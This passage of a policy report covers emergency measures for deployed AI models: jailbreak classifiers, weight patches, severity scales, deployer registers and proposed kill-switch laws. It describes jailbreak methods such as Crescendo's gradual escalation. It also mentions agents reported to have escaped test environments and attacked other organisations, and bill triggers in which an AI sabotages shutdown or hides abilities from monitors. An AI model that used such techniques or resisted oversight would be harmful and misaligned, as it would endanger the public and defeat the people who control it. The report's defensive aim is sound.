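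| Rollback | Hours, if someone kept the earlier version | Restores old faults and removes newer features | Yes | The host switches versions | The deployer needs the old files |
| Full stop | Hours for the switch, months for the fallbacks | Ends useful work as well | Yes, unless the developer destroys the model | The host refuses all requests | Each deployer must carry it out |

### Training a classifier from a few examples

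Suppose a researcher sends a developer three conversations in which an unusual wording got the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Three examples are too few to train a classifier, which might recognise only those three texts. Staff can ask another language model to write several thousand variants that keep the trick but change the poison, language, length or story. They try the variants on the developer's model and keep the ones that work. They also need harmless requests that look similar, such as a chemistry student's questions about pesticides, or the classifier may learn to block the topic instead of the trick.

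The finished classifier scores each request or answer, for example from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to be part of an attack. Staff choose the score at which blocking starts. They then test the classifier on variants they kept out of training, on other kinds of attacks, and on ordinary traffic.

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If a model receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a classifier that blocks 99% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless requests will stop 99 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately has its classifiers block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

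The classifier that ended Fable 5's suspension took about two weeks. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked the reported attack in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. This may be because the attack resembled an ordinary coding request. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the prompt was reportedly "fix this code".

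A high block rate against one attack technique is weak evidence that a classifier will block another. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a method identified by Microsoft in which a user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden subject. Microsoft found that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A classifier that checks each message separately could miss such an attack even after training on thousands of examples of another technique, so a developer would need one that reads the whole conversation.

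Independent tests found large differences between developers' overall safeguards, which include classifiers and other measures. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

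The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 tries would give an attacker about a 69% chance against the first model and 25% against the second. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation is a good reason to combine a classifier with account suspensions, so that an attacker does not get 20 tries.

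### Small patches to the weights

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that classifiers and user monitoring may suit companies that build on someone else's model. But a classifier is separate from the model, so a hospital that hosts its own copy of the model has to run a second system. A hospital without the staff or machines to do that could install a small correction to the model's weights instead.

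A language model's weights form large tables of numbers. In a method called low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves each table W unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, the patch for a 16-gigabyte model would be about 60 megabytes, which a hospital technician could download in seconds.

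The developer trains the patch on examples of the attack paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers so that the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible. Training changes only A and B. A deployer that keeps the patch as a separate file can remove it by no longer loading that file.

The developer tests the patch on its own weights W, but some deployers have changed theirs. If a bank has trained its copy further, its weights are W + D, where D is the bank's change. Adding the patch BA gives W + D + BA, which nobody has tested. The bank's training may weaken the refusals, or the patch may damage the skill the bank trained the model for. To find out, the bank would need examples of the attack, which the developer may be reluctant to share during an incident.

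With an open-weight model, a patch helps honest deployers whose customers might misuse the service, but attackers can simply leave it off.

### Why prepared measures go stale

A new version of a model may word its dangerous answers differently, and a classifier trained on the old wording may miss them. A patch to the weights fits only the version it was made from, since a new version's weights have different values and may differ in size. Deployers connect tools that the plan does not list, and hosts delete old versions. New versions also arrive quickly. As of November 2026, for example, Gray Swan's two newest reports covered models from different developers and were dated one day apart.

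O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to test updated models regularly for dangerous abilities, and to revise the response plan as staff, technology and risks change. A maintenance schedule based on that advice could require these checks for every update:

- Replay all stored attacks with the classifier on and then off. An attack that now fails with the classifier off is no longer a test of the classifier.
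- Send the new version a fixed set of ordinary requests, including medical and security work, and compare the share it refuses with the previous version's.
- Try several attacks that nobody used in training.
- Retrain any patch to the weights that the new version still needs, and test it on copies that large deployers have altered.
- Restore the previous version on a test server, time the process, and check that version for faults discovered since its release.
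- Switch off each tool in turn and record which customers' services fail.
- Check that caps, suspensions and the allowlist still work, and that the list includes new safety-critical customers.

The first two checks are easy to automate and could run on even the smallest update. Self-hosted copies add work because deployers update at different times. If deployers run five versions of a model, the developer needs either five tested patches or a published rule that it supports only the newest two versions. Under that rule, a deployer on an older version would know before an incident that its only options were to restrict or stop the model.

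### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce only a rude joke, so a developer needs a way to decide which ones justify disrupting its customers. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed measure of severity. It had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

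- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which it works. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort someone who has the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
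- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scorer assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero, and otherwise adds up the four scores to find the level. Staff can then raise the level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

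The draft measures capability gain against the tools that exist on the day of scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have been serious. Today the same result would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria. Two measure how serious the jailbreak is, and two measure how likely attackers are to find and use it. The four scores produce an overall rating from low to critical, and the score for capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises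 against relying on the scale before then.

The table applies the Forum's scores to two invented jailbreaks of a hosted model.

| | Wording that reveals an old flaw in shop software | Wording that unlocks most hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free scanners find the same flaw | 3: the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Scope | 0: it works for this flaw only | 3: it works for finding new flaws and, separately, for writing malware |
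| Ease of deployment | 3: a novice can paste in one prompt | 3: a novice can paste in one prompt |
| Ease of discovery | 3: someone posted it on a public forum | 0: a security firm found it with costly equipment and reported it privately |
| Suitable measure | Suspend abusers under the normal rules and add the wording to the next classifier update | Remove code tools for everyone outside the allowlist, and start training a classifier the same day |

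Adding the scores would give the two cases 6 and 9 points out of 12, which makes them look closer than they are. The rule on capability gain keeps the first case at the bottom of the scale. In the second case, the score for ease of discovery could go from 0 to 3 overnight if someone leaked the wording. The developer should therefore prepare for a full stop while the technique is still secret, by drafting a notice and making sure safety-critical customers are ready to use their fallbacks.

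If jailbreaks are scored by how much they add to existing tools, one developer's weak safeguards could lower the scores of jailbreaks in its competitors' models. Once attackers can get help from that developer's powerful model, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a better-protected model counts as a small gain, even though the danger to the public has stayed the same or grown.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* offers a formula without this problem. It bases 40% of the score on the share of developers and models affected, and 60% on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. But a trick that works on every model could score highly even if it gave attackers no new information. Capability gain is probably the better guide for choosing an emergency measure, provided that someone other than the developer checks the baseline, since a company scoring a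 jailbreak of its own product has a reason to find the gain small.

Both the CJS draft and the Forum's scale cover only hacking, so a delivery plan needs its own severity levels for malfunctions and for other kinds of misuse.

### What developers have published

Some of the 2023 recommendations have become common practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) has published a safety framework. Under these frameworks, the companies generally identify severe risks, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test models against those thresholds, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. The thresholds resemble the triggers that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but they are based on what a model can do. An incident plan also needs triggers based on what is happening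 to customers. The Forum's list of core components does not include fallbacks for customers or a way to contact deployers.

The Frontier Model Forum has also set up a channel for its members to share information about threats, its leaders told a US congressional subcommittee in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues had named the Forum as a suitable place for such exchanges. Members could use the channel to warn a developer that a jailbreak of a competitor's model also works on its own.

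European rules cover incident reporting and responsibility within the company. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An earlier version of the framework assigns responsibility for risks across the company, calls for outside assessments before and after release, and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents according to their severity. A developer that has judged an incident's severity to meet these deadlines will already have done part of the work of choosing a safety measure.

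Anthropic has made some of the more specific promises about jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing. It set no deadline for finishing the work and did not promise to notify deployers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring, isolated test environments and blocking classifiers for the company's internal use of its models, which is separate from sending a measure to customers.

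A basic step for other developers would be to accept jailbreak reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* found that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and allows them to tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A hospital technician who discovers that a vendor's tool will explain how to make a nerve agent may therefore find no suitable channel at the company that could train a classifier to block such answers.

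## Finding out who runs the model

A patch helps only the deployers that someone can find, so a deployer register lists them before an incident. Most of the information for the register already exists, but it is spread across companies that collected it for other purposes, such as billing.

### What each entry contains

The entry for the hospital in the earlier example would list the exact model version, the tool's purpose, any critical uses, a contact who answers at night, the vendor and cloud provider in between, and the fallback, which is reading the full record.

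The entry must give the exact model version because a fault may affect one release and not the next. For a self-hosted copy, it should also include a cryptographic hash of the weights. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, so the developer can use a match to confirm that the copy is the version it tested its patch on. If the hashes don't match, someone must still find out how the copy differs.

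A use is critical if a wrong answer or a sudden stop could injure people or cut off an essential service. A hospital might use the same tool to summarise records before surgery and to shorten its newsletter, but only the surgical use justifies an emergency call at night.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* asks organisations to have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. Organisations will not meet that target on a Saturday night if their only contact is a salesperson's email address. A duty desk's phone number is better than a named employee's because employees leave. Whoever answers needs the authority to switch the tool off.

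The developer needs the intermediary's name partly because the hospital may trust a call only from a company it already deals with. If the fallback entry is blank, stopping the model completely could itself cause harm. Vendors can update all six items when a customer renews its contract, and check the phone number whenever they change the model.

### Who holds the information now

| Route to the deployer | Who holds the information | What is usually missing |
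|---|---|---|
| Direct customers | The developer, in its accounts, bills and usage logs | Critical uses, fallbacks and a night contact |
| Customers of cloud resellers | The reseller or cloud provider | The customers' names, which the developer may never see |
| Products with a model built in | The software vendor | The customer's own knowledge of which model is inside, or that there is one |
| Downloaded weights | The download site, which may have account names or only a count | Who still runs a copy, where, and for what |
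| Altered copies | Whoever altered the model | A reliable link to the original |
| Agents that call several models | The organisation that set up the agent | A record of which models the agent can call |

Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies, especially larger ones, do not always know when vendors turn on AI functions in their products. Some customers already ask for contract terms that let them stop a vendor's AI. Those contracts could also require the vendor to name the model, announce any change of model, and keep a night contact for each customer.

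Downloaded weights are harder to trace because there are so many models and so few records of their use. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. Users added about 1.1 million of them in 2025, compared with about 100,000 in 2022. A search for deployers could start with the 97,940 models (3%) that had more than 100 downloads, though download counts don't show how widely a model is used. A hospital group might download a model once and install it at 40 sites, while a test program might download it every night and never use it. Hugging Face's records can list the base model of an altered copy if the uploader filled in that field, but copies that a bank alters and keeps to itself never appear there.

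An agent may plan with one company's model, write code with another's, and switch to a third if either is busy. Its entry should list every model it can call, because the backup model may have the same fault as the one it replaces.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers already collect customers' identifying details for billing and technical data for maintenance, and some could measure how heavily a customer uses AI chips. By design, they normally cannot keep or inspect some other customer information. A provider may therefore know who rents a server and how busy it is without knowing which model runs on it.

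*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal, suggested that providers also ask what the customer wants the computing power for and, where relevant, who sublets it. Those answers would fill two gaps in a register. However, the scheme was for customers that buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and a hospital that runs a finished model would buy far less.

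A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau and certain other places. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply when a permitted customer passes AI services on to a restricted one. Data centres may therefore need to rewrite their contracts to learn who their customers' customers are. If a data centre will not describe its customer checks, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

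The rule covers who owns the customer, so a provider could comply fully and still not know which hospitals run a faulty model. But it shows that a government can require suppliers to look beyond the first buyer. A provider already rewriting its contracts could add questions about model versions and who to contact at night with little extra work.

### Component lists for AI software

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its lists instead of examining every product. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and related documents. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) found that the main standards for ordinary software did not fully cover these additions. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reported that the AI versions still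 had no formal standard.

Erfan and colleagues tested how much such a list would contain today. They ran an open-source tool on 97,940 of the more popular models on Hugging Face and scored the resulting lists for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100. Every list had the model's name and version, but only 10% had a safety assessment and 0.2% had a meaningful description. None gave an intended use, which may reflect a limit of the tool as well as careless documentation.

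The complete fields are the ones a hospital needs to check whether it has a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) would make that check more certain by adding a hash of the model file. Better model documentation would not help a developer find out whom to phone, though, because a model's publisher can't know who will use it. The contact field in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), for example, is for the model's owner. These lists are most useful for products with a model built in, where the vendor could supply one with each release and the hospital could search it within minutes of a warning.

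### Identifiers for agents

Two agents built from the same release have the same model hash and version tag. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls these partial identifiers because they pick out a group of agents rather than a single one. It prefers cryptographically generated identifiers, which are unique without a central authority to issue them. An emergency plan needs both kinds, the shared hash to find every agent that has the faulty model and the unique identifier to find a single agent that is making unauthorised payments.

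An agent's unique identifier is of little use during an incident at night unless it leads to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registration that links each agent to a legally responsible person or company and to the documents that define the agent's authority. Such schemes are mostly still proposals. The five systems that *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares mainly help software find agents and the tools they offer. One of them, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, is a managed directory of a company's own agents. A bank could use such a directory to find its affected agents, but an outside developer would still have to ask the bank.

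### European registration and documentation duties

The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must register those used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules for these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the database will probably have few entries before then.

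The European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems in Annex III areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Legislators kept a simpler version of the requirement, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The firm also notes that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for an Annex III use may become a provider itself, which would put some altered copies in the database under that company's name.

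Even a complete database would be a poor register of deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the database records the system and its provider, and that it misses agents outside Annex III, which are probably the majority. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires public authorities to register their use of Annex III systems, so the database would list a public employment office but not a private recruiter using the same software.

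Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Most open-source models are exempt, although their deployers are already the hardest to find. Companies that receive the documentation have no duty in return to report who their customers are. A developer could partly make up for this by asking each company that requests the documents for a contact who can be reached at night.

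### How many deployments a plan would reach

Suppose a model has 10,000 deployments. The developer deals directly with 6,000 of them, 2,500 go through resellers, and 1,500 are self-hosted. If the plan reaches all of the direct deployments, 80% of those that go through resellers and 20% of the self-hosted ones, it reaches 6,000 + 2,000 + 300 = 8,300 deployments, or 83%.

That figure counts every deployment equally, whether it serves a newsletter or an intensive care ward. Suppose 1,000 of the deployments are critical. If they are split across the three routes in the same proportions as the rest, the plan also reaches 83% of them. But hospitals and banks often run their own copies because their data is sensitive, so the critical uses may be concentrated among the self-hosted deployments.

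| Route | All deployments | Reached | Critical uses, spread evenly | Reached | Critical uses, mostly self-hosted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Resellers | 2,500 | 2,000 | 250 | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| Self-hosted | 1,500 | 300 | 150 | 30 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,300 (83%) | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 1,000 | 470 (47%) |

In the last case, the plan still reaches 83% of all deployments but only 47% of the critical ones. If every critical use were self-hosted, the plan would reach 20% of them.

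The choice of coverage metric also affects where a developer spends its effort. Reaching every reseller customer would raise overall coverage from 83% to 88% and coverage of critical uses from 47% to 52%. If the developer instead registered the 600 critical self-hosted deployments and could then contact 90% of them, overall coverage would be slightly lower, at 87%, but coverage of critical uses would reach 89%.

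The total of 10,000 is a guess when anyone can download the weights. If there were 4,500 self-hosted deployments and the developer still reached only 300, overall coverage would be 64%. Planners should therefore report the number of deployments reached by each route and explain how they estimated the total. These figures measure only contact, and a deployer that has been reached may still take no action.

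### Objections to keeping a register

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, objected on privacy grounds to customer checks that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* explains that cloud providers would have had to keep foreign users' payment details and internet addresses for long periods, and sometimes disclose information that another US law protects. A deployer register needs no data about individual users. It can list an organisation's name and a duty desk's number. Some privacy regulators have defended registration. Europe's data protection bodies were among those who resisted the Commission's plan to narrow the EU database.

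Resellers have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists from developers, who could use them to sell to those customers directly. A customer such as a bank may also not want competitors to learn which model screens its loans. The reseller can keep the list private, forward the developer's emergency messages, and tell the developer only how many customers it reached. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar methods for sharing incident reports, including anonymisation and different levels of access. Forwarding adds a step that can fail, so the reseller needs a contact who can be reached at night too.

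Filling in another form and keeping it current is a burden for a small firm. The usual response is to register only critical uses, which in the example would cut the register from 10,000 entries to 1,000. A vendor could also fill in most of each entry for its customers. But registering only critical uses relies on deployers to recognise them, and a clinic that thinks of its tool as a typing aid might never register it.

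Attackers would value a list of hospitals that run a faulty model and have no fallback. Gekker and colleagues warn that a breach of an information-sharing system could increase the risk the system was meant to reduce, and they advise protecting it as a high-value target. Registering only critical uses makes this problem worse, because every entry is worth stealing. It is probably safer for each vendor or reseller to hold its own part of the register, while the developer holds only the night contacts for intermediaries and its direct customers. Attackers would then have to break into many companies to assemble the full list. Each holder should also keep a copy offline, in case the incident takes down the network that stores the register.

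## Deciding who may order an intervention, and when

With a complete deployer register, a developer or an official knows whom to call, but the person who answers may refuse to switch anything off. Deployers usually comply with a developer or vendor because their contracts require it. If no contract applies, or if the company that could stop the model prefers to keep it running, only a government can require a shutdown. The United States has no law written for this purpose. Two proposals from 2026 would let officials order a shutdown, and a third would leave the decision to companies.

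The power to order an intervention could go to the developer or to an official. If the hospital's summary tool starts to omit allergies, the developer knows most about the fault and can act soonest, but it loses money for every hour the model is off. It may also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion. An official has no revenue to protect, but may lack the technical staff to recognise a real emergency, and may stop a harmless model to avoid blame.

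The drafter must also decide what evidence officials need before issuing an order. Officials will act late if they have to wait for deaths, but they may cut off hospitals needlessly if they can act on a rumour. The choice of recipient matters as much, because an order to the developer can stop copies on the developer's own servers but not a copy that a hospital hosts itself. An order without an end date may outlast the danger, and if an appeal suspends the order, a dangerous model keeps running until the appeal is decided.

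### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering anything. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

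The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, but the final rules could leave these out.

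An emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
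- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill defines as a loss-of-control scenario.

The death threshold could delay an order for weeks. Suppose the allergy fault kills one patient for every 100,000 summaries, and hospitals produce 50,000 summaries a day. The tenth death would come after about 20 days, and someone would still have to trace the deaths to the tool. The company would then have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, so the Secretary might not hear of the fault until about 35 days after it began.

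Misuse fits the bill's list of covered incidents poorly. If researchers found a jailbreak that unlocked most of a model's hacking abilities, and nobody had yet used it, no covered incident would have occurred, because a dangerous ability alone is not on the list. The sponsors describe the bill more broadly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a remedy for the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities.

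The loss-of-control trigger is much wider because it doesn't require a minimum level of harm. An agent that changed one safety setting without permission could meet it. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a shutdown would be hard to defend in that case.

As soon as practicable after receiving an order, a company must preserve the model's weights and usage records, notify each operator or user of the order "to the extent practicable", and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or remote data, and reports the incident to Congress.

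The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused, so the company could wait a week for a first decision. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and provides no appeal for deployers who lose service.

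Breaking the Act's emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for breaking its other rules. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum emergency fine would equal about 15% of its revenue for as long as it refused to comply. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in only $1.4 million a day and could hardly afford to keep refusing. The Secretary can fine a company only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the fine can deter refusal but can't stop a model the same night.

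Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce the bill, though by then he will hold the fourth-ranking post in a House with a Democratic majority.

Critics doubt that officials could use the power in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a computer intrusion. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His objection about speed is strong for an attack that lasts minutes, but weaker for a fault like the missing allergies, which could do harm for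 weeks. His objection about competition depends on how much companies compete on safety now. FAR.AI's test of four models' safeguards suggests that some companies already do much less than others.

### Whom an order would reach

The bill applies to companies that operate and offer a model, whether or not they trained it, although its sponsors write about developers. In the hospital example, the cloud provider runs the model and sells access to it. If the provider earned $500 million from that model last year, the Secretary could send it an order directly. The developer would also qualify if it ran the model for its own customers and earned enough from it. The software vendor probably earns too little to qualify, and the hospital doesn't qualify because it does not offer the model to anyone.

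This works well for hosted models, because a few large companies can stop most of the copies. If the hospital hosts its own copy, it would receive at most a notice, which must describe the order and how it might affect the hospital. The bill does not require the hospital to stop the model, and the hospital would not face the $20 million fine. The developer's licence might let it demand a shutdown, but if the hospital refused, enforcing that right in court could take longer than the emergency.

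The audit might not reveal the gap either. In the earlier example of a model with 10,000 deployments, the companies running the hosted copies could truthfully confirm that they had shut those copies down, even if all 1,500 self-hosted copies were still working. The words "to the extent practicable" also excuse a company that does not know its customers' customers. A company that kept no deployer register could therefore find it easier to comply than one that did, because there would be fewer people it could practicably notify.

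Open-weight models fit the definitions even less well. A developer that publishes weights for download may not be offering a hosted service or anything "similar", and it earns little from free downloads. It could therefore fall outside the bill even if thousands of organisations run its model. The drafters seem to have noticed this problem, since the Secretary must consider how a model's weights are made available when updating the definitions each year.

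Read literally, the revenue test also misses new models. A model released in February 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its operator might not qualify until January 2028. A court or the Secretary could avoid this result by counting earlier versions as the same technology. Amending the bill would be simpler, and the gap is worth closing because people know least about the faults of new models.

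A separate clause could let the Secretary order a critical deployer, such as a hospital, bank or power company, to stop using a named model, with smaller fines and more time to switch to a fallback. Regulators that already supervise those industries could deliver the order, since they have the deployers' addresses and the deployers would recognise them.

### The Senate bill and California's proposal

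Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a bill that would let AI developers decide when to use a kill switch. The AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build one in. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to the Turkish news site Anews, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

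Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay. The objection blocked the faster route, but the bill could still go through the ordinary procedure. Letting the company control the switch avoids the risk that an official will stop models too readily, but it adds little when the company has misjudged the danger.

California's proposal would let the state act when a company will not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, he told state agencies to recommend a way to require a switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November.

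Companies would have to develop independently verified containment procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. A bill would have to define refusal carefully, because a company that says it is still investigating has not refused and could go on investigating for days.

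UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would allow an order before harm occurs, given "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the system. Legislators could instead require "credible" evidence, which would permit an earlier order. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after each order.

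This design is better than H.R. 9917 on timing and duration, because officials could act before the tenth death and would have a duty to end the order. The reported terms still concern developers, so a hospital running its own copy of the model would be no easier to reach. A state order could also affect people in other states, because the same servers may answer requests from both California and Ohio.

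The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Congress could limit what the state does. Broadband Breakfast reports that a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list does not include shutdown orders, so the bill might block California's plan for faster incident reports without affecting the shutdown power. One of the sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

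### Powers already in force

Some American officials may have broader powers than these proposals suggest. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and it is unclear how a court would treat a governor who used one to seize a data centre. Federal officials have narrower tools, including export controls and binding patch deadlines for federal agencies.

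In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall aims to disable the copies that deployers already have. The Commission has had this power since August 2026, and it can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's procedures are better suited to months of correspondence than to an emergency. For example, the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue in which the company can offer its own commitments.

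National authorities in Europe can go further, because the AI Act counts deployers as "operators". If an authority finds that a dangerous AI system breaks the rules, it can require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which cannot exceed 15 working days. An authority could use this power directly on a hospital, though for many high-risk systems the rules that the hospital or its vendor might break do not apply until December 2027.

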